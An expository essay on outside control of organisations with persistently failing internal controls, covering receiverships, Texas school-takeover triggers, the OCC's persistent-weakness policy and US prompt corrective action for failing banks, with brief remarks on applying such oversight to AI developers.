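# Outside control of organisations whose internal controls keep failing, and its application to AI developers

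## What outside control of a failing organisation is

Outside control of an organisation means that a court, a regulator or a government gives an outsider some power over how the organisation runs, because its own checks have failed and it has not repaired them. The organisation may be a public body, such as a prison system, a housing authority or a city council, or a regulated company such as a bank. The outsider's power ranges from only reading records and reporting on them to replacing the management. Courts and regulators developed most of the practice in a few sectors, and the control failures at AI companies in 2026 have raised the question of how much of it would apply to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

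### Internal controls and their layers

Internal controls are the rules, checks, monitoring and audits an organisation uses to keep its own conduct within set limits. Most are routine, such as having one employee enter a payment and another approve it, or comparing the ledger with the bank statement each month. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an error before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards so that someone can correct it. Under the same rules, managers separate incompatible duties. The employee who authorises a payment should not also hold the money and keep the books, because that person could steal and then hide the theft.

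A control can fail even when staff follow it. In August 2020 Citibank, which handled the payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders some interest but sent them about $900 million. Three people had to approve the transfer, and all three did, wrongly believing that a setting in the payment software would keep the principal inside the bank. Staff noticed the next day, but ten asset managers refused to return the money, and in February 2021 a federal judge in Manhattan sided with them. Claims Journal (2022) reported that an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, and that the debt had not been due for another three years. GAO claims only "reasonable" assurance for internal controls because people make mistakes, managers override the rules, and two employees who collude can defeat any division of duties between them.

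Organisations therefore use layers of staff to run and check their controls. The usual scheme is the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the operating staff and their managers, who run the controls as part of their ordinary work. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who advise, monitor and challenge the first but belong to management and so are never fully independent of it. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two do their jobs. Auditors take no management decisions and have free access to people and data. The head of internal audit reports to the board, which hires and fires them and can meet them without management present. The current version of the model, one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three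 Lines Model*, found the core structure unchanged.

None of the three lines can force a repair on an unwilling management. Auditors report, and the board decides whether anything happens. Either step can fail. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for a third line at AI companies but concedes that senior management can capture it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, cite research on company directors which found that a board cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight at once. The organisation has no internal layer above the board.

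In a regulated industry, government examiners are the next to notice problems that an organisation's own controls miss. In January 2023, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, said that some banks come to depend on examiners as a "fourth line of defense" (Hsu, 2023, *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage*). He proposed comparing the number of problems that supervisors find with the number that the bank finds and fixes itself. If supervisors consistently find more, the bank may be becoming unmanageable.

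### Receivers who preserve and receivers who repair

The best-known outside controller is the receiver, a word with two meanings. *Receiverships* (Hogan and Pezold, 2021) describes the ordinary kind as a neutral person who takes control of property in a lawsuit, typically a business or real estate, and preserves it until the court decides what should happen to it. Creditors of an insolvent firm want a receiver because the managers might otherwise run down the assets. This kind of receiver is concerned with the firm's conduct mainly where it affects the value of those assets.

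The other kind of receiver takes over an organisation in order to change what it does. *Receiverships in the Prison Litigation Context* (Weingart, 2011) describes this as the most invasive remedy available to judges in prison cases, because it completely displaces a public agency's leadership to make the agency meet its constitutional obligations. The plaintiffs in these cases want medical care or safety, not a share of the prison's assets. Reform receivership is the model for dealing with failed internal controls. Bank receivership is mostly of the asset-preserving kind, but the rules that apply before it also have lessons for reform.

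Insolvency law and institutional reform nonetheless have much in common. In *Courts As Institutional Reformers*, Noonan, Lipson and Simon (2017) compare court-led reform of public agencies with reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, in which a company restructures under a court's supervision and keeps trading. Both begin with proof that an organisation has failed to meet its obligations on a large scale, and both exist because claimants acting one by one could not make the organisation change. In both, the court usually leaves daily operations to managers and concentrates on how they account for themselves. Few people dispute that courts may reorganise companies in this way, and Noonan and colleagues conclude that those who accept it have little reason to call court-led reform of public agencies illegitimate.

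This is persuasive as an argument about legitimacy, but it is a poorer guide to how hard the work is. A Chapter 11 case rarely takes more than two years from the first negotiations to the completion of the plan, and one study that Noonan and colleagues cite found that 70% of very large companies survived as going concerns. Court supervision of public agencies sometimes lasts decades. A debtor is more or less done once it has sold what it must and paid what the plan promises, whereas a prison has to manage how its guards treat prisoners for as long as it operates.

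### Who can hold the power

Apart from receivers, the law provides for several other outsiders. The rows below give the typical arrangement for each; statutes and court orders vary.

| Outsider | Who appoints | What the outsider may order | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A court, sometimes on the parties' agreement, or an agency | Nothing; inspects, reports and may mediate disputes | The court or agency |
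| Special manager | In EU banking law, the authority that handles failing banks | What the board and shareholders could order, under the authority's control | That authority |
| Government commissioner | A minister, as with failing English councils | Whatever falls within the functions that the minister transfers | The minister |
| Conservator | A regulator acting under statute, as with the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 | What directors and officers could order, with the aim of restoring the firm | The regulator, which may itself be the conservator |
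| Receiver | A court or agency | Some or all of what management could order | The court or agency |

An outside controller's title does not reliably show what powers they hold. Noonan and colleagues' list of receiverships and related remedies includes a "compliance director" for the police in Oakland, California, and a "transportation administrator" for a special-needs school programme in Washington, DC.

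The main difference in the table is between the monitor, who has oversight but not control, and everyone else. In the management literature that Manheim and Homewood review, control includes the capacity to start, limit or stop an action, while oversight means watching what other people do, with or without stepping in later. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if it is backed by control. A monitor who sees a failure coming therefore has to persuade somebody else, usually a judge, to act, and the failure may happen before that person does.

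### Why repeated failure is different

Most organisations that make mistakes are never put under a receiver, and they shouldn't be. According to Hsu, even well-managed large banks can have several open findings from examiners at once, and banks usually clear them on schedule. So a bank's failure to fix a finding is better evidence that it is badly run than the finding itself. Hsu treats repeated failure to fix deficiencies as "presumptive evidence" that a bank has reached the limits of its manageability, so the bank must prove otherwise.

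A hypothetical example shows how fast this evidence can build. Suppose that when a regulator tells organisations to correct a problem, nine in ten have an 80% chance of doing so, and the tenth has only a 10% chance. An instruction to an organisation with no history then has a 73% chance of working. That chance falls to 57% after one failure, 32% after two and 16% after three. After three failures, the odds are about ten to one that the organisation belongs to the group that rarely corrects itself, although that group makes up only a tenth of all organisations.

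The arithmetic depends on each miss being new evidence, which it may not be. If one impossible deadline caused all three misses, the second and third add very little. Public agencies often say the legislature has not given them enough money, and sometimes they are right, in which case a new manager would face the same shortage.

Repeated failure also doesn't show whether an organisation is unwilling to change or unable to. The difference matters because a heavier penalty might move managers who don't care, but it can't give an organisation an ability it lacks. The Boston Housing Authority, which went into receivership around 1980, seems to have been partly a case of inability. As Noonan and colleagues recount, the court noted that the authority had hurt its own chances of getting funds by failing to produce meaningful budgets, in part because it had left the post of budget officer empty for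 more than eight months. The post had funding, but while it was empty there was no budget officer to carry out another order for better budgets.

An organisation can also be unable to fix its controls for reasons that changing personnel won't solve. Hsu mainly argues that some banks are too large and complex for anyone to manage, so new executives, bigger repair budgets and more compliance staff will have limited effect. Hsu's remedy is to shrink such a bank by selling businesses. Repeated failure is therefore a good reason to stop sending instructions, but deciding what to do instead, including whether to replace the managers, requires knowing why the repairs failed.

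### What outsiders do not know

An outsider usually knows less about the organisation than the people whose decisions they override, and may be no more competent. Hsu describes bank executives rolling their eyes at examiners who presume to know the business better than they do. Hsu answers that examiners' findings draw on their agency's experience of many banks over many years, which no single bank can have. This is a fair defence of the findings but a less convincing one of taking over, because an examiner who can recognise a bad control in a payments department may still not know how to run the department.

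Noonan and colleagues give a different reply to critics who say that judges lack the expertise to reform prisons or schools. They point out that courts mostly don't try to run them. The parties negotiate a plan, experts advise, and the existing managers carry it out. But this reply applies only when the existing managers stay. If a receiver replaces them, someone has to supply the knowledge they had.

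Much therefore depends on who the outsider is, and courts have disagreed about what to look for. A judge in Hinds County, Mississippi, rejected the local government's candidate for receiver of its jail because, Vital City reports, the candidate's experience was in prisons rather than jails. California's receiver for prison medical care, by contrast, is a law professor. Vital City's *Fixing New York City's Jails* describes the choice as between a corrections professional and a turnaround specialist from another field. The same choice arose over Rikers Island, New York City's jail complex. Candidates who know an organisation well may also be too close to it. Weingart found that receivers drawn from the executive branch, the side of government at fault, often had conflicts of interest that undermined the remedy.

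The objection is strongest where the relevant knowledge is scarce. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight means little unless the overseer understands how a system's parts interact and how it responds to change, and few people outside the companies that build the newest AI systems understand them that well. The objection is weaker where the failure comes from neglect, such as a post left unfilled. In either case, outsiders should be compared with the organisation's actual managers, who by then have missed several chances to fix the problem.

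### From trigger to exit

Rules for outside control generally handle this uncertainty by leaving the measures that demand the most of the outsider until late. First comes a trigger, a stated condition that allows or requires an outside body to intervene. The organisation then gets a remediation window, a fixed time to repair the failure on its own, which makes sense because its staff know the most about it. If it doesn't succeed, intermediate measures follow that don't require an outsider to run anything. A regulator or court may send in a monitor or impose an activity cap, which stops the organisation from growing or limits its operations until it has repaired its controls.

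Takeover comes after that, if at all. Vital City's *Lessons on Receivership in Correctional Settings* counts only twelve receiverships in the history of American prisons and jails. The last stage is exit, when the organisation has to meet some test before it gets its powers back. The test needs to cover whether the repairs will last once the outsider has gone.

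## When repeated failure counts as persistent

A regulator that intends to act on repeated failure has to define "repeated" in advance. "Persistently weak controls" is too vague to serve as a trigger, because an organisation can dispute the phrase for years and officials who would rather not act can always conclude that the weakness is not yet persistent. Holding back when there are grounds to act is called forbearance. A testable condition at least makes forbearance visible, because two people who read the same file should agree on whether the organisation has met it.

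The drafter of such a condition must set the number of failures, choose a test that somebody will run on schedule, and decide who scores it. The drafter must also specify whose failures are added together, since a school district has many schools and a bank has many departments, as well as the period over which failures count and the event that cancels them.

### Four forms of trigger

The simplest test of persistence is a run of consecutive failures. Bad luck alone will rarely produce a long run, so an organisation that meets the condition can't easily blame chance. But a single pass resets the count to zero, so an organisation that fails four times and then barely passes has the same count as one that has never failed.

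If failures are counted within a period instead, a single pass does not reset the count. Texas does this for charter schools, which private operators run with public money. Under a 2021 state act, a charter is to expire if its holder received unacceptable academic ratings in any three of the five preceding school years. Unsatisfactory financial ratings count in the same way, and so does a mixture of the two. Ordinary Texas school districts are judged on consecutive failures. A charter operator that fails, passes, fails, passes and fails has therefore met the condition for losing its charter, while a district school with the same record has a count of one.

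A trigger can also depend on how long a poor rating lasts. This suits regulators who already rate organisations on a scale, because a rating combines many findings and one minor lapse is unlikely to change it. The drawback is that examiners know what another poor rating will trigger, and those who think the consequence too harsh can avoid it by rating slightly more leniently.

Under the last form, failure counts as persistent if the organisation does not finish the repairs required by an order before the deadline. This comes closest to what people mean by persistence, but its reliability depends on how the order is drafted. If an order calls for "improved oversight", nobody can prove that the work is unfinished, and if it has two hundred detailed items, almost every organisation will miss one. Somebody also has to check that the repairs work, which takes longer than reading a test score.

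### The Texas five-year rule

Section 39A.111 of the Texas Education Code, *Continued Unacceptable Performance Rating* (2026), sets a very firm trigger for intervention. If one campus has an unacceptable rating for five consecutive school years, the state education commissioner "shall order" either the closure of the campus or the appointment of a board of managers to govern the whole district in place of the elected trustees. The commissioner can choose between the two but has no general discretion to do neither.

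Under the Texas Education Code's *Continued Unacceptable Performance Rating* (2019), the sanction followed three consecutive unacceptable years after the state had ordered the campus to submit a turnaround plan. A late order would therefore have delayed the sanction. Since the 2021 amendment, the count has depended only on ratings.

In Texas, five consecutive failures can take a school much longer than five years, because some years don't change the count. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Consecutive Unacceptable Counts Roadmap* (2026), an F adds one to the count. A school's first two Ds since 2019 leave it unchanged, and the third and any later ones add to it. An A, B or C resets both the count and the tally of Ds to zero. Years without a rating also leave the count unchanged. *More than a dozen Texas school districts close to triggering state takeover* (Menchaca, 2026) describes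 a junior high school in the Coldspring-Oakhurst district that has not earned a passing grade since Texas began issuing A–F school ratings in 2019, but was only on its fourth consecutive failure in 2026.

Texas intervenes in stages before taking over a school district. After one unacceptable rating, a school must write an improvement plan, and after two it must get the commissioner's approval for a turnaround plan. The Texas Education Agency monitors that plan through the third and fourth unacceptable ratings.

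The trigger also depends on the state releasing ratings. The Texas Tribune reported in August 2025 that a record five districts had reached the five-year threshold, after the state released three years of ratings in one year. Texas had replaced a district's board and superintendent only about ten times since 2000. Of the five districts, Fort Worth underwent a full takeover in March 2026, while Wichita Falls kept its leadership and now pays for a state-appointed conservator to oversee reforms, according to Austin Current's *Taxpayers pay the price when Texas education department takes over school districts* (2026).

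The current case is in Austin, where two middle schools, Burnet and Webb, received their fifth consecutive F in 2026, and the district appealed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD superintendent certifies parent petitions to close Burnet, Webb Middle Schools* reports that parents of more than half the pupils at each school have since petitioned for closure, hoping to prevent a takeover. The closures still need the commissioner's acceptance. Even if both schools close, the threat of a takeover may soon return, because Menchaca found nine other Austin campuses with four consecutive failures.

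A known deadline gives districts a reason to improve their schools, but also to avoid reaching the failure limit by other means. Some do both. The Spring district raised one chronically failing high school by 21 points, to a C. Handing a school to an outside operator, such as a charter network, pauses some sanctions for two years. A district can also close a school before a fifth failing rating, though Texas has partly blocked this by letting a closed school's rating history pass to the school that receives most of its pupils. Menchaca reports that four San Antonio schools reached four failures. The district arranged partnerships for two and closed a third, but the state transferred the fourth school's history to another elementary school. Any rule that counts failures needs a provision for transferring records, or an organisation can escape its history by reorganising.

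A firm trigger is also harder for a new government to disable. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to dismiss the commissioner and end state takeovers, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Houston ISD prepares for possible transition*. A new commissioner could avoid future takeovers by ordering closure each time, but the state would have to change the statute to stop ordering either closure or takeover.

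### What each count catches

To compare consecutive and cumulative counts, suppose a sound organisation fails a yearly test with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.8, and assume for now that the years are independent. The chance of failing five years out of five is then 33% (0.8⁵) for the bad organisation and 0.001% (0.1⁵) for the sound one.

Now suppose the trigger is at least three failures in five years. The bad organisation has a 94% chance of meeting it (20% for exactly three failures, 41% for exactly four and 33% for five). The cumulative rule therefore finds nearly three times as many bad organisations, but about one sound organisation in 117 (0.9%) also meets the condition by bad luck.

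The difference in waiting time is just as large. If a test has failure probability *p*, the average wait for five failures in a row is (1 − *p*⁵) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*⁵) years. The bad organisation passes one year in five, and each pass resets the count, so its average wait is 10.3 years. A rule that looks for three failures in any five-year stretch catches the same organisation in 3.8 years on average. But a sound organisation would trigger the three-in-five rule about once in 240 years, compared with once in 111,000 years for five in a row.

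Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens when the threshold is met. Among 1,000 organisations, 100 of them bad, the three-in-five rule would pick out about 94 bad ones and 8 sound ones over five years, whereas requiring five failures in a row would pick out 33 bad ones and almost certainly no sound ones. Eight unnecessary appointments seem acceptable if the only consequence is a monitor, since the looser rule finds 61 more organisations that need one, but eight mistakes look much worse if an elected board is removed each time. A rule can therefore use the looser count for monitoring and a stricter one for takeover.

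These figures make both rules look better than they are, because a school's ratings in different years are not independent. Texas ratings rest largely on a standardised test. The San Antonio Report notes that much research links results on such tests to poverty, and Menchaca found that nearly every school close to the trigger had a higher share of low-income pupils than the state average. Texas tries to correct for this by using the better of two scores, one for achievement and one for progress, as the main part of the rating. Any remaining error will probably recur the next year, because the school will serve much the same neighbourhood.

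We can see how much this matters by keeping the example's overall failure rates at 0.1 and 0.8 but letting failures cluster. A sound organisation that failed last year now has a 50% chance of failing again, and a bad one has a 90% chance.

| Trigger | Bad, independent years | Sound, independent years | Bad, clustered failures | Sound, clustered failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five failures in five years | 33% | 0.001% | 52% | 0.6% |
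| At least three in five years | 94% | 0.9% | 85% | 5.6% |

Clustering makes the five-in-a-row rule better at finding bad organisations, but it multiplies the rule's false alarms by about 600. The three-in-five rule finds fewer bad organisations and produces more false alarms. Among the same 1,000 organisations, it would now pick out 85 bad ones and 51 sound ones, which is a poor basis for drastic action. In the extreme case, the test wrongly fails the same tenth of sound organisations every year. Both rules then produce false alarms for 10% of sound organisations, and counting failures over more years doesn't help. Only a different kind of evidence would help, such as an inspection of what the organisation did after its first failure.

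Clustering also affects a political argument about the Texas rule. State senator Molly Cook objects that a trigger based on one campus is unfair to large districts, and plans a bill that would require 10% of a district's campuses to fail, according to The Texas Tribune's *Houston Democrats push for guardrails on school takeovers* (2026). In a district with 100 campuses, all sound, the chance that any of them fails five years running is about 0.1% if failures are independent and 47% if they are clustered. Cook's objection is therefore weak if failures are independent, but good to the extent that ratings repeat the same error, as they probably do to some degree. The bill would fix the problem for large districts, but in a district with ten campuses or fewer, one failing campus would still meet the 10% condition.

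### The OCC's policy on persistent weaknesses

In May 2023 the OCC adopted a policy for banks that combined the three forms of trigger that the Texas district rule does not use. It appeared as an appendix to the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023), a manual for the agency's staff, and applied mainly to large or highly complex banks. Examiners rate banks from 1, the best, to 5, both overall and on components such as capital, liquidity and management. Under the appendix, a bank could show persistent weaknesses in any of these ways:

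- Its overall or management rating was 3 or worse for more than three years, or it had three or more poor assessments of its risk management for that long.
- It failed to adopt, carry out and stick to all the repairs that a formal enforcement action required, in a timely manner.
- It had multiple enforcement actions, new or still outstanding, during a three-year period.

Meeting one test was enough, so a bank's unfinished repairs would still count even if a year with a better rating restarted the period for the ratings test. The wording was looser than in Texas, because the appendix listed the tests as things that persistent weaknesses "may include" and gave no number for "timely" or "multiple".

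The policy created a presumption that the OCC would take additional and increasingly severe measures when deficiencies continued, recurred or grew over a prolonged period, but officials could still decide against doing so.

The OCC could first fine the bank, require its board to oversee a repair plan for the whole enterprise, restrict its growth, business activities or dividends, or make it invest in particular operations and hold more capital. If the weaknesses remained, the OCC would consider making the bank reduce its assets, sell subsidiaries or business lines, or leave some markets. Michael Hsu had proposed this remedy four months earlier for banks too large to manage. When the OCC announced the policy, Hsu said that growth restrictions and divestitures would follow "when warranted" (OCC, 2023).

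The new presumptions may also have been a response to the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023. The consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (2023) read them as an attempt to end the kind of forbearance seen at both banks, although the OCC had supervised neither.

### Why the OCC deleted the policy

The policy lasted a little over three years. On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a bulletin that replaced the manual and deleted the appendix. The agency kept most of the powers that the appendix described, but it dropped the stated conditions for using them against persistent weaknesses and the presumption that it would use them.

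Under the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), by contrast, a bank generally gets an opportunity to repair its deficiencies before any enforcement action, and another before each more severe one. Examiners should choose the least intervention reasonably necessary. They may escalate faster with large or complex banks, and the OCC reserves the right to take any legally supportable action at any time. The manual mainly describes how a good record helps a bank, because escalation may be unnecessary where managers have a history of correcting problems. If a bank fails to comply with a formal order, the OCC "considers" whether to take further action.

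On the same day, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued a joint rule that also changed which problems count, effective from 2 November 2026. It defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds for enforcement against a bank. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must either have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners' formal demands for correction, called matters requiring attention, now need either an actual violation of law or a similar financial basis, with a somewhat lower standard of likelihood.

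Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*, a law-firm analysis, points out that the definition of financial harm covers every component of the bank rating except management. This is a large change for internal controls, because under the 2023 policy a poor management rating that lasted more than three years could by itself mark a bank as persistently weak.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, gave the agency's reasons in an OCC news release (2026), saying that examiners should put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The agencies summarise similar arguments from commenters who supported the rule in the Federal Register (2026). One commenter asserted that a high share of examiners' findings concern non-financial risks and that bank staff spend more and more time addressing those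 findings. Another argued that findings issued privately to one bank at a time had come to replace public rulemaking. In the ABA Banking Journal, the head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the prospect of more consistency and predictability.

Opponents replied that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, so a regulator that waits until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. They also feared that the standard would miss unlikely but very costly risks, and that banks would neglect their controls to improve their financial results. The agencies answered that commenters had not demonstrated the link between weak procedures and later losses, and that the claim did not match their supervisory experience. On incentives, they said they expect banks to operate prudently.

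Neither side offers much evidence in this exchange. The agencies are right that nobody should assume a missing document predicts a bank failure, and a supervisor who lists every defect makes the serious ones harder to see. But their answer on incentives is only a hope, and a bank that has left the same control broken for years is the least likely to fulfil it. Both sides of the wider debate also cite the bank failures of 2023 as support. Federal Financial Analytics sees them as a case of supervisors waiting too long, while the OCC and the FDIC cite them to show that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risk. The two readings are compatible, since a supervisor can look at the right risk and still wait too long, but only the first is a reason to have a rule about persistence.

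The new framework does leave one route for control failures that threaten no financial harm. If a large or complex bank has serious internal control deficiencies, the OCC may issue a notice of deficiency, which requires the bank to submit a plan for meeting the agency's safety and soundness standards. If the bank doesn't submit a plan or doesn't follow it, the OCC may impose a binding safety and soundness order. This is a failed-repair trigger, but the OCC doesn't have to act on it. The maximum consequences are also less severe than in ordinary enforcement. According to the 2023 manual, a wilful violation of a safety and soundness order is not grounds for receivership, unlike a wilful violation of a cease-and-desist order, the usual formal order against a bank.

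## Rules that force a regulator to act: failing banks

A regulator that can choose when to close a weak bank will often wait, even when waiting is likely to be more expensive. Suppose that closing a bank today would cost the government's deposit insurance fund $30 million. If the regulator waits a year, the bank is equally likely to recover at no cost to the fund or to fail and cost it $100 million. Waiting costs $50 million on average, so the regulator should close the bank now. But everyone sees the harm from closure immediately. Branches shut, employees lose their jobs, and the owners lose their investment. The owners can also say for years that the bank would have recovered, and nobody can prove them wrong. An official who waits has a 50% chance of never having to explain anything, and even if the bank fails, may have left the agency by then.

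Deposit insurance makes it easier for a regulator to delay acting on a failing bank, and makes the delay more costly. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money, so the bank can stay open for a long time. Its owners, who by then have little left to lose, may approve risky loans, because they keep the gains if the loans are repaid and the insurance fund bears most of the loss if they aren't.

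Banks also come to expect leniency. A regulator can announce that it will close weak banks early, but bankers know it will face the same unpleasant choice when a bank becomes weak, so the announcement doesn't make them much more careful. Large banks have the most reason to expect leniency. Some officials interviewed for GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), and one industry group, said that large banks short of capital are more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time.

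One remedy is to limit the regulator's choices in advance. After hundreds of American savings institutions collapsed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed federal regulators for acting too late and too gently. Congress responded in 1991 with a law on "prompt corrective action", which requires regulators to take increasingly severe measures as a bank's capital falls.

### The five capital categories

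A bank's capital is roughly its assets minus its debts. It belongs to the owners and absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund. Section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code sorts banks into five categories by capital and leaves most of the thresholds to the regulators. The regulators use several capital ratios, and a bank that falls short on any one drops to the lower category.

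The table uses the simplest ratio, capital as a share of total assets, with the thresholds that GAO listed in 2011. It follows an invented bank that owes its depositors $940 million and keeps losing money on property loans. (The lowest category uses a slightly different measure of capital, which the example ignores.)

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Invented bank | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
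| Well capitalised | 5% or more | $60m of $1,000m (6.0%) | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to under 5% | $45m of $985m (4.6%) | The same limit on dividends |
| Undercapitalised | 3% to under 4% | $37m of $977m (3.8%) | A repair plan and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Over 2% to under 3% | $27m of $967m (2.8%) | At least one measure from a list that includes forced share sales and dismissals |
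| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | $18m of $958m (1.9%) | Normally a receiver within 90 days |

Losses of $42 million, only 4.2% of its original assets, take this bank from the highest category to the lowest.

The law starts to constrain the bank before it is in serious trouble. Suppose that after the first loss, when the bank is still adequately capitalised, its directors want to pay an $8 million dividend. The law forbids this because it would leave the bank with $37 million of capital, or 3.8% of assets.

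The bank then loses $8 million on loans and becomes undercapitalised anyway. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to act on it. The regulator may accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, but the company's liability is limited to the lesser of 5% of the bank's assets and the capital shortfall. Until the regulator accepts a plan, the bank's average assets may not grow from one quarter to the next. After that, they may grow only in line with the plan, and only if the capital ratio is rising fast enough. The bank also needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business.

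A bank can become subject to the next set of measures by losing more capital or by failing to repair itself. If an undercapitalised bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan in time, or materially fails to carry it out, the regulator must treat the bank as if it were significantly undercapitalised.

At that stage the regulator has to take at least one measure from a long list. It can make the bank shrink, stop a risky activity, sell a subsidiary or hold a new election for its board. It can order the bank to dismiss directors and senior executives, but only those who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised, which protects managers who arrived too late to have caused the problem. The regulator must force a sale of shares or a merger, restrict dealings with affiliated companies, and limit the interest rates the bank pays on deposits, unless it determines that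 these measures would not help. Senior executives can't receive a bonus or a pay rise without the regulator's written approval.

### The 90-day deadline and its extensions

Suppose the invented bank becomes critically undercapitalised on 31 March 2027. Its regulator has 90 days, until 29 June, to appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator. The regulator may take other action only if the FDIC agrees that this would better limit the fund's long-term losses, and it must first document why. That decision expires within 90 days, by 27 September. The regulator must then appoint a receiver or conservator, or make a fresh decision, which expires by 26 December.

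Under these rules, a regulator that wants to keep a failing bank open must justify this in writing every 90 days and persuade a second agency, the FDIC, each time. In ordinary enforcement, the regulator can leave the bank as it is by doing nothing. Many state-chartered banks have the FDIC as their main federal regulator, so no second agency has to agree in their case.

Extensions are also limited. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins after 270 days, in this case January to March 2028, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is substantially complying with its plan, is profitable or has steadily improving earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must both certify that such a bank is viable and not expected to fail. A bank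 can therefore stay open for about a year after its capital has almost gone, but only if officials keep approving it.

The law also makes the cost of delay easier to see. If a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must report within six months on why the loss occurred and how the agency supervised the bank. Anyone can request the report. The threshold rises to $75 million when the inspector general expects a wave of failures.

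### GAO's review of 2011

The law had its first severe test in the financial crisis that began in 2007, and Congress told GAO to study the results. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved, many through mergers, at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and in reasonable health.

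All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without going through the process. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The law requires regulators to close a bank while it still has some capital on its books, so the fund would lose little or nothing if the books were right. But a loss of 27.7% at the invented bank would be $265 million. Since the bank owes depositors $940 million, a loss that large means the receiver recovers only $675 million from assets that the bank valued at $958 million. The $283 million gap is nearly sixteen times the bank's remaining capital. Some of the gap would come from the expense of closing the bank and selling its loans in a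 hurry, but its size suggests that many loans had gone bad before the accounts showed it.

GAO reached the same conclusion from the banks' data: capital falls late, because borrowers stop paying before the bank records the loss. The gap in bad loans between the banks that later failed and healthy banks began to widen in 2006, although most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Once capital fell, it often fell too fast for the stages to matter. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Of the 270, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they entered the process, so they skipped the stage designed for a repair plan. The invented bank would also skip that stage if it recorded its $42 million of losses in a single quarter.

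Regulators had usually noticed the trouble much earlier. GAO found that regulators had put 82.5% of 252 failed banks on a watch list within two years of failure, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. The share was about 22% for banks that failed later. The law restricted forbearance only at the end of a bank's decline, and regulators continued to wait before that point, when they still had a choice.

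Regulators would have been wrong to close every bank on a list. The FDIC had 860 banks on its problem list in the third quarter of 2010, and only 157 banks failed that year, so fewer than one in five listed banks can have failed that year. GAO also built a statistical model from measures such as bad loans, earnings and holdings of securities, which a bank can sell quickly to raise cash. In early 2008 the model put the average chance of failing within a year at 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the law, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. If those estimates were accurate, four out of five banks with a 20% risk would survive the year, so that level of risk justifies requiring a bank to fix its problems but not appointing a receiver.

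The regulators defended the law mainly as an orderly way to close banks. FDIC staff said the 90-day deadline gives them and potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank's loans, which leads to higher bids. State regulators, who had closed few banks since the savings and loan crisis, got instructions to follow and some protection from pressure to keep a bank open. The FDIC added that many banks hold extra capital to stay well above the triggers.

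These benefits are plausible, and GAO's comparison could easily have missed them. The comparison group had only 25 banks, which tended to be larger and may have relied more on unstable funding. Banks that raised capital early to avoid the triggers would not appear among the failures. Higher bids would also fit the small difference GAO found, since 1 to 3 percentage points would be worth $10 million to $29 million at the invented bank. GAO therefore showed that the law didn't prevent large losses, but not that it had no effect.

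The FDIC and the Federal Reserve also objected to the period GAO chose, because few troubled banks could raise capital during the crisis. GAO replied that a crisis is when the law matters most. This seems right, because a rule for failing banks is of little use if it works only when few banks are failing.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

In March 2023 two large banks failed without triggering the law. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and Signature Bank in New York had $110 billion. Both had grown very fast and relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, which depositors have good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had also bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. But GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that at the end of 2022 Signature's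 main capital ratio was 10%, and the ratio at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was 12%, above the average for similar banks.

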